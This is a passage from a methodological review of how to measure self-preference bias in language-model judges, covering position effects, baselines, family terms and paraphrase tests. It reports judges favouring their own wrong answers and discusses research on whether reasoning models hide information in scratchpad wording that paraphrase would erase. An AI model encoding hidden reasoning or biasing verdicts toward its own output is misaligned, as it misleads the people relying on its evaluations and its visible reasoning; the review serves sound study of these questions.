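Showing each pair in both orders does not fully remove position effects from the matrix. Laurito and colleagues give the example of an evaluator that chooses the first text 80% of the time regardless of content, and the model's text in 90% of the remaining cases. Across both orders, it chooses the model's text only 58% of the time. Position bias like this pulls a cell towards 0.5, and it distorts γ if it is stronger on the diagonal than elsewhere.

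Żatuchin found large differences of this kind. When Llama-3.1-70B judged its own product descriptions, order decided 72% of the items, compared with 26% in the comparison cells. Llama's own cell was 0.195 lower than those cells, but 0.019 higher once Żatuchin removed the items that order had decided. Mixtral's cell moved in the opposite direction, from 0.121 above the comparison cells to 0.002 above. Żatuchin concludes that position bias leaves the premium unchanged, because its effects cancel out on average. But Żatuchin had the records to check this in only four rows, and two large errors that happen to cancel are weak evidence that errors cancel in general. Experimenters should record the position chosen in every trial.

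### Why thousands of trials can mislead

Żatuchin analysed the 21,828 valid trials in the three matrices individually, using a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of choosing the model's text. The own-model effect was +0.135 in log-odds with a standard error of 0.034, about 3.9 standard errors above zero. On its own, this result would lead a researcher to report a highly significant self-preference.

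Running 500 trials in which GPT-4 judges its own film summaries mostly gives a more precise estimate of how GPT-4 treats those summaries. The trials cannot show whether models in general favour their own text, because GPT-4 may like those summaries for reasons unrelated to authorship. The regression nevertheless treats every trial as independent evidence about self-preference. The data contain only 15 own-model cells, and the strength of the evidence depends on how much results vary between cells.

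For products and films, that variation was much larger than sampling error would produce. After accounting for the known effects, the variance between cells was 3.7 times the expected amount for products, 7.4 times for films and 1.1 times for papers. Results for a single cell could also vary widely between runs. In three runs with the same prompts, GPT-3.5 chose GPT-4's film summaries over human ones 54%, 66% and 70% of the time, although sampling error should be about two points. It also failed to give a valid answer in 22, 94 and 142 of each run's 500 trials.

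The variance across all cells was 4.0 times the expected amount. A rough correction would double the standard error, leaving the effect about two standard errors above zero. This is still slightly stronger evidence than the permutation test gave, partly because films make up more than half the trials and had the largest premium. Films were also the noisiest collection, so an analysis that weights them most heavily is hard to trust.

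### More models rather than more trials

The standard error of the premium shows how best to spend a budget. With k models and n trials per cell, it is

SE(γ) = √{[σ² + p(1 − p)/n] / (k − 1)}

where p is the typical share of choices for the model text and σ is the noise between cells that remains however many trials each one contains. Extra trials shrink only the second term in the square brackets. Extra models reduce both.

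Żatuchin estimated σ at 0.037 and calculated the chance of detecting a true premium of 0.05 when p is 0.7:

| Models | Trials per cell | Total trials | Standard error | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 5,000 | 0.025 | 66% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 25,000 | 0.020 | 81% |
| 5 | 3,000 | 75,000 | 0.019 | 85% |
| 8 | 200 | 12,800 | 0.019 | 86% |
| 10 | 200 | 20,000 | 0.016 | 92% |

Eight models with 200 trials per cell do as well as five models with 3,000 per cell, and use about a sixth as many trials in total. The percentages are approximate because σ comes from only three small matrices.

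The permutation test also needs at least four models to reach the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Three names can be arranged in only six ways, so the p-value can never be below 1/6, or about 0.17. Żatuchin writes that three models are enough to detect a premium of 0.10, but the permutation test cannot do this at the 0.05 threshold. With four models, the lowest possible p-value is 1/24, or about 0.042, and the test gives it only if the real arrangement scores higher than all the others.

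### When own text repeats the model's beliefs

A matrix from another experiment gives a much larger premium. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, studied question answering with two conflicting passages, one retrieved from Wikipedia and one written by a model. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 served as both writers and readers. The matrix covers questions for which only the Wikipedia passage led the reader to the right answer. Each cell contains the score

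(g − r) / (g + r)

where g is the share of answers that followed the generated passage and r the share that followed the retrieved one. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a perfect reader would get −1 on these questions. The readers instead tended to follow the generated passage. When each read its own passages, it gave the right answer to between 15% and 22% of the questions.

Żatuchin calculated a premium of +0.148 from this matrix, with a p-value of 0.042, the smallest possible with four models. The premium's scale is twice as wide as a share from 0 to 1, so +0.148 equals about 7 percentage points in the share of answers that followed the generated passage.

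The premium is hard to interpret as a preference for one's own writing. The models wrote their passages from memory, so a model that wrongly believes a film came out in 1994 will put that date in its passage. When it later chooses between that passage and Wikipedia, it may pick the passage because it agrees with the date, regardless of who wrote it. Tan and colleagues found that readers still preferred generated passages that contradicted their prior beliefs, so agreement cannot fully explain the preference for generated text. But their finding concerns generated text in general, and agreement could still explain why a model's own passages did better than other models'.

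Tan and colleagues also used a different set of questions for each pairing of writer and reader, because they selected questions based on the answers the reader gave from each passage alone. Part of the apparent own-model effect could therefore come from the questions selected for the cells where the writer and reader are the same model.

Żatuchin contrasts this design with that of Laurito and colleagues, in which the human and model descriptions supposedly used the same facts. This is roughly true for products and papers, but for films the models received only the title and year and had to recall the plot. Films were also the only collection with a premium close to significance. That may be a coincidence, but an evaluator could have preferred its own film summaries because they matched its memory of the plot.

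To check whether an evaluator favours its own text only because the content matches its own answer, an experimenter can have each model write passages for both answers, including the one it judges incorrect. If the evaluator still favours its own passages when they support that answer, agreement does not explain the preference. The experimenter can also give every model the same complete set of facts, so that the texts differ mainly in wording.

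### Add a term for family

Llama 2 7B was the one reader in the question-answering experiment that did not favour its own passages most. It relied more on those of Llama 2 13B. A family term can capture this:

yᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + γ[i = j] + λ[i and j are different models in one family] + errorᵢⱼ

Both γ and λ now measure a difference from unrelated models. When Żatuchin fitted them together, the self term was +0.203 and the family term +0.163. The underlying averages were 0.595 for a reader's own passages, 0.555 for its relative's and 0.393 for the other family's. A reader's own passages therefore averaged only 0.04 higher than its relative's, so most of the apparent own-model effect extended to the family. With only two families, the family estimate is very uncertain (p = 0.17).

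In the matrices from Laurito and colleagues, the family term was slightly negative for all three collections. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were the only related models, so the estimate depends on two cells per matrix and is weak evidence about family preference. Studies with other designs have found clearer evidence for such a preference.

An experiment needs several models in each of several families to separate the two terms. Four families of three models give 144 cells, of which 12 are own-model cells, 24 pair a model with a relative and 108 pair unrelated models. To test whether a model favours its own text over a relative's, the experimenter can shuffle evaluators' names only within families, which leaves the family structure intact. This design allows 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 1,296 arrangements, compared with only four for two families of two models.

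### An equally wrong answer by another model

A matrix requires many models, but researchers often want to know about one judge. Many count how often the judge votes for its own answer when that answer is worse than a rival's. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out a flaw in this measure. A judge that could not solve a problem may also be unable to judge answers to it. If it guesses, it will vote for its own wrong answer half the time, even without any self-preference.

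Their correction, the evaluator-quality baseline, replaces the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also wrong. For each question x,

Δ(x) = s(x, own wrong answer) − s(x, other model's wrong answer)

where s is the probability that the judge votes for that answer over the same rival answer. If several other models also got the question wrong, the experimenter averages over them. A judge that only guesses gives both answers 0.5, so the difference is zero. The average of Δ over all such questions is the judge's excess preference for its own wrong answers.

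Roytburg and colleagues applied this to reproductions of four earlier studies. For mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, they could check which answers were right. For open-ended tasks, other models decided which answer was worse. These are some of the results:

| Judge and task | Vote for own losing answer | Excess over other models' losing answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU (multiple choice) | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
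| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH-500 | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 35.5% | +0.3 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 18.7% | −12.6 points |
| GPT-4, CNN/DailyMail summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

The excess tended to be larger for more capable judges. On MMLU it rose steadily with size across five Qwen2.5 models, from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 19.3 at 72 billion. But capable judges make fewer mistakes, so their figures are based on few questions, only 20 for Qwen2.5-72B on MATH-500. Letting the judges reason before voting reduced the excess in some cases and increased it in others.

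The negative results for news summaries are weak evidence against the founding study by Panickssery and colleagues, which found that GPT-4 strongly preferred its own summaries. Roytburg and colleagues replaced GPT-4's summaries with ones by the newer models Llama-3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes-3-405B. GPT-5 had judged both GPT-4's summary and its replacement to be worse than the rival summary, but the replacement could still have been better than GPT-4's.

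### What the 51% and 89.6% refer to

The abstract and introduction describe the overall result differently. The abstract says 51% of "examples" remain significant, "covering 89.6%" of the self-preference, which sounds as if these examples account for nearly all of it. The introduction attributes the 89.6% to the judges' uncertainty, so the conclusion treats the remaining 10.4% as real self-preference.

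The detailed results support the introduction. They cover 54 combinations of judge and task, and 28 of these (52%) have a significant excess, so the "examples" in the abstract must be these combinations, not individual comparisons. Subtracting the baseline reduces the vote for the judge's own losing answer by an average of 89.6% without the four news-summary combinations, and 93.5% with them. The introduction also states that 44% of the experiments show no bias or a negative one, but the results give 21 of 54, or 39%.

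The 89.6% is easy to misread, even when described correctly, because subtracting a baseline was bound to remove much of the original measure. That measure was the full probability of voting for a losing answer, which is well above zero for any judge that makes mistakes. The excess that remains is more informative. Outside the news summaries, judges gave their own losing answers an average probability of about 39%, about 5 points more than they gave other models' losing answers. That average bias is modest, but for some judges the bias was over 20 points.

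The result did not depend much on how Roytburg and colleagues chose the replacement answers. Excluding models from the judge's own provider made little difference. They also tried only answers with the same mistake as the judge's, or only models of similar ability. In both cases the excess stayed positive for Llama-3.3-70B and the two largest Qwen2.5 models, though it was sometimes much smaller.

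### Equal quality in twenty judges

The third approach is to compare answers of equal quality. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models answer 100 prompts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25. Each model then judged pairs containing its own answer and an equally good one, in both orders, and the researchers measured how often it chose its own answer both times. They also gave it pairs of equally good answers by other models, designated one answer in each pair, and subtracted the rate at which it chose that answer both times.

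Eight of the 20 judges favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three were close to neutral:

| Judge | Chose own answer in both orders | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.741 | 0.434 | +0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.566 | 0.341 | +0.226 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.395 | 0.371 | +0.024 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.119 | 0.271 | −0.151 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.193 | 0.422 | −0.229 |

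Seven of the 20 judges failed the researchers' competence test, which required picking the clearly better answer at least 80% of the time. Four of the seven were close to guessing. Among the 13 that passed, six favoured themselves, five favoured others and two were close to neutral, so poor judging alone does not explain the split.

The matrix premium γ is an average over models, so it can be near zero even when individual models have strong biases in opposite directions. In these results, the 20 differences average only about +0.02, although individual judges range from −0.23 to +0.31. An experimenter should therefore also report how far each diagonal cell lies from the value predicted by the rest of the matrix. Each of those figures depends on a single cell, so the experiment should be repeated on several collections of text.

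Yang and colleagues' baseline usefully corrects for judges that are swayed by position, but it does not remove general preferences for style, although they say it does. In their definition, every pair of other models' answers appears twice, with each answer taking a turn as the designated one. The baseline is therefore half the share of pairs in which the judge makes the same choice in both orders. A judge that both prefers and writes long answers would choose its own nearly every time, while its baseline could not exceed 0.5.

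The standard of equal quality is also loose. The cutoff for treating two answers as equal is a difference of 0.25 points, but the two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer. The results by task type are even less reliable. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scores above 0.33 on each of three types that together make up 86 of the 100 prompts, but only 0.124 overall.

### Combine the baseline with other judges

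Both of these designs hold the judge fixed and change the text. In the notation of the matrix, replacing judge j's own answer with one by model k gives

yⱼⱼ − yₖⱼ = (aⱼ − aₖ) + γ

apart from error. The judge's leniency bⱼ disappears, but the difference in appeal between the two answers remains. Two wrong answers can differ greatly in how convincing they are, and a model that writes persuasive wrong answers may persuade every judge, including itself.

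Showing the same pairs of answers to other judges helps separate an own-model effect from a difference in the answers' general appeal. Suppose a judge votes for its own wrong answers 45% of the time and for other models' equally wrong answers 30% of the time, a difference of 15 points. If unrelated judges also vote for the first set 12 points more often than the second, the own-model effect is only 3 points. If they vote for both sets equally often, it is the full 15. The other judges should be about as good at the task as the first, because a judge that can spot the mistakes will reject both sets and make the difference in appeal look smaller than it is.

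## Test sensitivity to paraphrase

Paraphrasing is meant to change only a text's wording, whereas swapping the evaluator's answer for another model's changes the content too. The experimenter rewords a text that the evaluator wrote and checks whether the evaluator prefers it less often or predicts different next tokens after it. If either happens, experimenters usually conclude that the evaluator favours its own wording.

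One comparison can't support that conclusion. The paraphrase may be clumsier, longer or slightly less accurate than the original, and almost any edit to a model's input changes its predictions a little.

### Every paraphrase has an author

If the evaluator paraphrases a text it generated, the paraphrase is a draw from p(x | w, c′, T), where the context c′ contains the original text and an instruction to reword it. Only the prompt has changed, so the paraphrase is still same-weights text. An evaluator that prefers the paraphrase as much as the original may be responding to a style that both versions share.

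If another model paraphrases the evaluator's text, the result keeps the evaluator's facts and argument, and often its order and length, but the words are the other model's. An experimenter will underestimate self-preference by counting this text as "other" if the evaluator's preference depends on content, or as "own" if it depends on wording.

Models can sometimes identify which part of their own text another model has edited. Zhu, Bassman and colleagues, in *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text*, had one model write a story and a second model edit part of it, then asked the first model which part had changed. Across six models and 36,000 stories, accuracy was consistently above chance, but it varied greatly between pairs of models and fell as the stories got longer. An edit can also break the flow of a story, so the first model may have found the edited part without recognizing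 the wording as foreign.

### Why rewording lowers a text's probability

The main theoretical reason to expect sensitivity to paraphrase comes from research on detecting machine-written text. In *DetectGPT*, Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model's samples tend to lie near local peaks of its log-probability, so almost any small rewording lowers their log-probability. With human text, some rewordings usually raise the log-probability and others lower it, so the changes roughly cancel.

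Their detector measures this with the perturbation discrepancy:

d(x) = log p(x) − average of log p(x̃)

where x is the passage, p is the model under suspicion and each x̃ is a slightly reworded version of x. To make the rewordings, the researchers hid random two-word spans until they had covered 15% of the words, and a separate model, T5, filled the gaps. They typically made 100 versions of each passage. A large d suggests that the model wrote the passage.

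The link to peaks comes from calculus. Suppose f is the log-probability and z is a small random step in meaning or phrasing, equally likely to go in either direction. Then

f(x) − average of f(x + z) ≈ −½ × tr(H)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of f at x, and tr(H), the sum of its diagonal entries, measures the total curvature. The slope disappears from the formula because steps up and down cancel. What remains is positive at a peak.

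Across five models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters, the detector's average AUROC on news articles was 0.97, compared with 0.83 for log-probability alone. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that models "essentially watermark themselves implicitly", because the models favour particular phrasings that look arbitrary to a human reader.

A sampled text is usually far less probable than the greedy text for the same prompt. It is at a "peak" only in the sense that it is more probable than its average rewording, so the size of the drop in log-probability depends on how the text is reworded. If the model draws a fresh sample under the original prompt, the average drop is zero, because both texts come from the same distribution. If the rewriter inserts random words, the log-probability will fall for nearly any text, including human text. Mitchell and colleagues found that random replacements worked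 badly for this reason, and that larger versions of T5, which presumably wrote more natural rewordings, gave better detection.

DetectGPT reports a test in which GPT-2, GPT-Neo and GPT-J each scored text from all three models. Detection of machine-generated text was best when a model scored its own output, but some models were better scorers than others regardless of which model wrote the text. A drop in log-probability after rewording therefore doesn't show that the evaluator itself wrote the text.

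### A lower temperature makes a larger drop

The drop also depends on how predictable the original words were. If the rewriter replaces m tokens and leaves the predictions for the others unchanged, then

drop = m × (average surprisal of the new tokens − average surprisal of the old ones)

Even with the same weights and rewriter, the drop in log-probability after a paraphrase depends on the temperature used to generate the original. In the earlier example, the three possible tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If a rewriter replaces 15 of 100 tokens with tokens chosen evenly from the three, the new tokens have an average surprisal of 1.42 nats. The log-probability of the text then falls by an average of 16.0 nats if the original was greedy, 14.1 if its temperature was 0.5, 9.3 at temperature 1 and 5.0 at temperature 2. An experimenter who paraphrases the evaluator's greedy text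 and a rival's temperature-1 text could therefore find a larger drop for the evaluator's text because of the temperature difference alone.

A larger drop in log-probability after rewording does not always make detection easier. In *DetectLLM*, Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) tested several detectors on text sampled at different temperatures. As the temperature fell from 1 to 0.5, the AUROC of the plain log-probability rose from 0.81 to 0.99, while DetectGPT's stayed between 0.86 and 0.90 and was lowest at 0.5. In DetectGPT, Mitchell and colleagues divide the drop by its spread across the rewordings, so the score does not rise when both grow in proportion. These AUROC figures therefore can't be used to infer the size of the drop.

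Other decoding rules also matter. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023), a faster relative of the method, had an average AUROC above 0.99 on text sampled with top-p, with top-k and at a temperature of 0.8. But Dubois and colleagues lowered detectors' AUROC from near-perfect to almost zero by adjusting the repetition penalty, which makes the sampler avoid words it has already used. The penalty moves a text away from the model's most probable wording before any paraphrasing.

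Findings about detectors may not apply to evaluators. DetectGPT scores a passage and a hundred alternatives, while an evaluator reads one version and answers a question about it. Nobody has shown that evaluators compute anything like the curvature that DetectGPT estimates.

### Changing two words

In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) took the idea from these detectors and tested it on judges. They used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about English passages of around 4,200 words. Each model read the passage, chose one of four options and gave a short reason. A judge then compared two models' answers, in both orders, and picked one as correct. The researchers discarded verdicts that changed with the order. They also discarded pairs in which both answers were right or both were wrong.

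The five main judges were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-4-Scout, Llama-4-Maverick and DeepSeek-V3, all run at temperature zero. Mahbub and Feng were most interested in harmful self-preference, where a judge picks its own wrong answer over a rival's right one. The three larger judges were more accurate overall, but lost more accuracy than the smaller ones when their own answer was wrong. DeepSeek-V3 gave its own answers a 73% win rate, when the true rate was 66%. In the harmful cases, whether a judge claimed an answer as its own and whether it preferred that answer had a correlation of 0.63.

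The researchers then had Llama-3.3-70B replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms, avoiding common function words and any word from the question. All five judges chose their own wrong answers less often. So did four further judges:

| Judge | Accuracy when its own answer was wrong | Overall self-recognition accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8% → 33.5% | 8.3% → 7.1% |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.8% → 32.2% | 67.0% → 65.9% |
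| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% → 31.4% | 76.2% → 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% → 63.9% | 46.2% → 42.8% |

Mahbub and Feng conclude that the swaps weaken self-recognition and that self-preference falls as a result. Both measures fell, but not in proportion. Mistral had the largest gain in accuracy, although its recognition was already far below chance and fell by only about one point. GPT-OSS's recognition fell three times as much, but it had the smallest gain in accuracy. The recognition and accuracy figures cover different sets of answers, so they needn't match exactly, but they are weak evidence that the swaps reduce self-preference by weakening recognition.

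Curvature is not a convincing explanation either. Mitchell and colleagues' detector still had an AUROC above 0.8 after T5 had replaced nearly a quarter of each passage. Replacing two words with synonyms would leave most of the curvature signal intact unless the answers were very short.

### Did the edit damage the answer?

A synonym can be slightly wrong, so a judge may reject an edited answer because it reads worse. To check for this, Mahbub and Feng had 30 annotators compare 500 answers before and after the edit, with five people judging each answer, and found no significant preference. If the 2,500 judgments were independent, this test would usually have detected a preference as small as 53% to 47%. An evaluation by a separate model, OpenAI's o3, also showed little change in quality.

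In the third and most informative check, each judge also evaluated the same edited answers in pairs written by two other models. Its preferences changed much less than when one of the answers was its own. The edits damage the text equally in both conditions, so damage alone can't easily explain the difference. It could still explain some of it if judges are less certain about pairs containing their own mistakes, because a small edit reverses an uncertain verdict more easily.

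Mahbub and Feng also made the swaps in answers that the judge had got right, and concluded that judges still preferred their own correct answers. Across both kinds of case, accuracy rose for six of the nine judges but fell by 0.3 points for Mistral-Small-24B, 1.1 for Llama-4-Maverick and 2.8 for DeepSeek-V3. These three had become more accurate when their own answer was wrong, which suggests that they chose their own correct answers less often. Their results would fit a general loss of preference for the edited answer, whether because it was less familiar or because it was worse. The baseline that Roytburg and colleagues use would help show how much of the starting bias was just difficulty with the question.

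Code allows a stricter check on meaning, because the original and restyled programs can be run and their outputs compared. Mahbub and Feng had Qwen3-Coder-480B restyle wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B, and discarded the 2% whose output changed. The two Llama models then judged the restyled solutions against correct ones by six other models. Accuracy rose in eight of the 12 combinations of judge and competing model, and stayed the same in four. Recognition fell in seven, rose in two and stayed the same in three.

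The largest gain came when Llama-3.3-70B judged its own code against GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Its accuracy rose from 22.7% to 54.5%, while its recognition barely changed (13.6% to 14.3%). These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 22 problems, so the result could be partly due to chance, but it is the opposite of what the recognition account predicts.

### When the judge rewords its rival

Synonym swaps remove only a little of the judge's style. To remove the difference in style altogether, Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's words. Self-recognition and harmful self-preference both rose, although the researchers had expected self-preference to fall further.

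Their explanation is that the answers didn't differ in style, so the judge chose the one it agreed with. The judge and its rival had picked different options when they answered the question. A judge that still rates its own option as correct will vote for it in any wording, and may also use the option to identify which answer it wrote.

This is plausible, but the paraphrasing may also have made the rival's answer worse. The judge was paraphrasing an argument for an option it had rejected, and it could have weakened the argument without changing the option. The third-party comparisons covered synonym swaps and other light edits, such as spelling errors, but not these full paraphrases. Unrelated judges could check for this by comparing the rival's answer before and after paraphrasing.

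A further experiment separated style from belief by pairing the judge's chosen option with an explanation by the rival, and the rival's option with an explanation by the judge. The three stronger judges became more likely to choose the rival's correct option when they had written its explanation, while the two weaker judges became less accurate. Mahbub and Feng interpret the stronger judges' shift as a preference for self-written text, but stronger models probably also write more persuasive explanations, and an explanation for the right option is easier to make convincing.

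### When a third model rewords both answers

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same style, either "attractive" or humorous. They measured bias with the DBG score, which is the judge's win rate for its own answers minus the win rate that a panel of other models gave those answers. If a judge prefers its own answers 60% of the time and the panel prefers them 52%, the score is 8 points.

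The panel normally consisted of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3, but DeepSeek-V3 sat out this experiment because it had written the new versions. In a separate check of the full panel, it agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 pairs. The rewriting experiment used 500 open-ended requests from AlpacaEval, with these results:

| Judge | Its opponent | Rewritten style | DBG before | DBG after |
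|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | Attractive | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | Attractive | 18.7 | 7.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Humorous | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Humorous | 8.4 | 5.9 |

With 500 requests, a single win rate has a standard error of about two points, so the two changes for the large judges are too small to mean much. The fall from 18.7 to 7.2 is much larger than that error. Chen and colleagues conclude that a shared style reduces self-preference, and that content may account for what remains.

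The small judges' DBG scores could have fallen without any change in preference. Suppose a weak judge guesses, so that its own answers win 50% of the time. If the panel gives those answers a win rate of 30%, the judge's DBG score is the difference, 20, although it has no self-preference. Now suppose DeepSeek-V3 rewrites both sets of answers and removes some of the faults in the judge's. The panel's win rate rises to 42%, and the judge's score falls to 8. Guessing may also explain why Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, paired with a much stronger model, had a DBG score of 41.7. To rule this out, an experimenter should report the panel's win rate before and after rewriting, not only the DBG score.

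Chen and colleagues checked that rewriting had preserved the meaning by plotting numerical representations of the original and rewritten texts, which overlapped closely. The overlap shows that both versions covered similar topics, but such a plot could easily fail to show a lost caveat or a corrected mistake.

Their result contradicts Mahbub and Feng's less than it appears to. In the multiple-choice experiment, the answers always disagreed about a fact, so the judge's belief about that fact could decide its choice once the style was the same. Answers to an open-ended request often agree on the facts and differ mainly in presentation, so belief has much less influence on the choice. The rewriting also differed. In one experiment a third model reworded both answers, and in the other the judge reworded only its rival's.

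### Training two models on the same text

Chen and colleagues also tried to make two models' own wording more alike. They fine-tuned the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same collection of 200,000 conversations, UltraChat. The resulting models had DBG scores of 2.1 and 1.1 when judging each other's answers against their own. For the companies' own chat versions, which had different post-training, the scores were 6.1 and 7.6. (The paper also gives 10.5 and 2.1 under the names of the chat versions, but the surrounding text suggests that these are the base models' scores.)

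The lower scores are consistent with self-preference depending on differences in style. They don't isolate the effect of wording, because shared training also gives two models similar content and similar standards for judging answers. As the models' output distributions become more similar, any judge has less difference to base a preference on.

### Paraphrased reasoning

Exact wording could also matter because a model might rely on it to work out its answer. A reasoning model writes a long scratchpad before answering, and every token it writes becomes input for the next. If a model had learned to store information in arbitrary choices, such as using a numbered list instead of bullets, a paraphrase would destroy that information while leaving the apparent meaning intact.

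Roger (2025), in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, tested sensitivity to paraphrase on an early checkpoint of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrased 10,000 scratchpads in which the checkpoint had solved mathematics problems correctly. The experimenters then fine-tuned one copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model on the paraphrases and another on the originals. The two copies had almost the same accuracy on the MATH benchmark, with a statistical uncertainty of about one percentage point.

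Two comparisons show that the test could have detected an effect. A model trained to answer with no scratchpad did poorly, and so did one trained to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering, so accuracy depended on the content of the reasoning. Randomly deleting 5% of the words from the training scratchpads reduced accuracy slightly in a smaller model, and deleting 20% reduced it a lot.

Readers of the post raised several objections:

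- A paraphraser might translate a hidden code instead of erasing it. If it turned every numbered list into a bulleted one, the trained model could learn the new version of the code just as well.
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet might share the code, since it comes from the same developer.
- Mathematics may give a model little reason to hide anything, especially without strong pressure to keep its reasoning short.
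- A model could also reason its way to a conclusion it already favours, using arguments that look innocent. That is a matter of content, and a paraphrase would keep it.

In response to the first objection, Roger argued that the paraphraser ran at temperature 1 and visibly standardised the text, so it must have broken a good part of any such code, perhaps at least a fifth. On that assumption, hidden reasoning could account for at most about 7 percentage points of accuracy, while the whole scratchpad added more than 50. This rough bound depends on a guess about how much of the code the paraphraser broke.

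Preparing text for paraphrasing while a model is using it can itself lower the model's accuracy. In an exploratory test in the same post, Roger asked the model to divide its reasoning into marked blocks so that each could be paraphrased. This request lowered accuracy by 7% before any paraphrasing took place. If he hadn't tested the request alone, the loss would have looked like evidence that the model needed its exact wording.

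Wording can still affect how well a model learns. *Shape of Thought*, a later study, used a language model to paraphrase reasoning written by people, which brought it closer to the distribution of the model being trained. Training on the paraphrases improved performance, though they may have been clearer as well as more familiar. The result is compatible with Roger's, because human prose differs from model prose much more than one Claude model's prose differs from another's.

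Neither study measured preference or recognition. A model can reason equally well from a paraphrase and still prefer the original when it acts as a judge.

### Five texts for one prompt

To separate wording, style, content and damage, an experimenter can prepare five texts for each prompt, using the evaluator and one rival model:

| Text | Source of the content | Source of the wording | Rewritten? |
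|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Evaluator | Evaluator | No |
| Resample | Evaluator, in a second draw | Evaluator | No |
| Self-paraphrase | Evaluator's original | Evaluator | Yes |
| Rival's paraphrase | Evaluator's original | Rival | Yes |
| Borrowed answer | Rival's answer | Evaluator | Yes |

The evaluator compares each of the five with the rival's unedited answer, in both orders and in a new session. Both models should receive the same rewriting instructions and use the same temperature. The experimenter should remove paraphrases that change the meaning or the length too much. Roger, for example, discarded scratchpads whose length had changed by more than 25%, about a tenth of them.

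The following preference rates are invented. In this example, the two models' answers are equally good, so an unbiased evaluator would choose each unedited text 50% of the time.

| What drives the preference | Original | Resample | Self-paraphrase | Rival's paraphrase | Borrowed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact wording of one text | 70% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The wording of a first draft | 70% | 70% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
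| The model's general style | 70% | 70% | 70% | 50% | 70% |
| Content | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| Content, with damage from rewriting | 70% | 70% | 55% | 55% | 35% |

The first row should never occur in a clean experiment, because an evaluator can't tell an original from a resample. A gap suggests a formatting leak or earlier training on those particular texts. Selection can also cause a gap if the experimenter keeps only questions that the original got wrong, because some resamples will be right and no longer comparable to the original. Keeping only resamples that chose the same wrong option makes them comparable again.

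In the second row, the evaluator favours the wording it produces when answering the prompt directly, but not the wording it produces when rewriting. We would expect this pattern if evaluators were sensitive to the peaks that Mitchell and colleagues describe. The same weights produced the self-paraphrase, but from a different prompt.

If general style causes self-preference, the evaluator should favor a rival's answer rewritten in the evaluator's wording. If content is the cause, the evaluator should still favor its own answer after the rival paraphrases it. Mahbub and Feng's belief-based explanation predicts the second result.

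A self-paraphrase can score below the original either because rewriting damaged it or because the model prefers first-draft wording. The borrowed answer distinguishes these explanations. It has the same content as the answer it is compared with, so if it is chosen well under 50% of the time, that suggests rewriting made it worse.

### Working through a mixed result

Real results will usually combine several causes. Suppose the rates are 72% for the original, 72% for the resample, 68% for the self-paraphrase, 58% for the rival's paraphrase and 56% for the borrowed answer. A simple model is

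rate = 50 + style + content − damage

where each term applies only to texts that have the feature. The self-paraphrase differs from the original only by damage, which is therefore 4 points. The two paraphrases of the original differ only in style, which is worth 10 points. The original is 22 points above 50, so content is worth the remaining 12.

The borrowed answer then provides a check on the simple model. It has the evaluator's style and has been rewritten once, so the simple model predicts 50 + 10 − 4 = 56%, as in the example. If the real figure were 45%, the simple model would be wrong. One possible reason is that the evaluator does more damage when it rewords an argument it disagrees with, which is the worry about Mahbub and Feng's judge paraphrases.

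An evaluator may choose its self-paraphrase 4 points less often than its original because paraphrasing damaged the text, because it prefers first-draft wording, or both. If unrelated judges show the same gap, damage is the better explanation. If they choose both versions equally often, the evaluator is responding to something specific to its own first drafts.

Detecting differences this small takes a lot of data. With 500 prompts and independent verdicts, the standard error of a difference between two rates near 70% is about 3 points. The experimenter would need around 2,000 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point gap. Fewer may be enough if verdicts on the same prompt tend to agree, because the experimenter can then analyze the differences within each prompt.

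The resample also provides a baseline for changes in individual verdicts. If the evaluator changes its verdict on 20% of prompts when the self-paraphrase replaces the original, and on 19% when a resample does, the paraphrase has almost no effect beyond that of resampling. The 20% figure alone would overstate the evaluator's sensitivity to wording.

### What to compare a KL shift with

Some experimenters may prefer to measure the evaluator's next-token probabilities, which can change even when its choice doesn't. The original and its paraphrase contain different tokens, so the comparison has to come at a shared point after both, such as the first token of the verdict. The shift is

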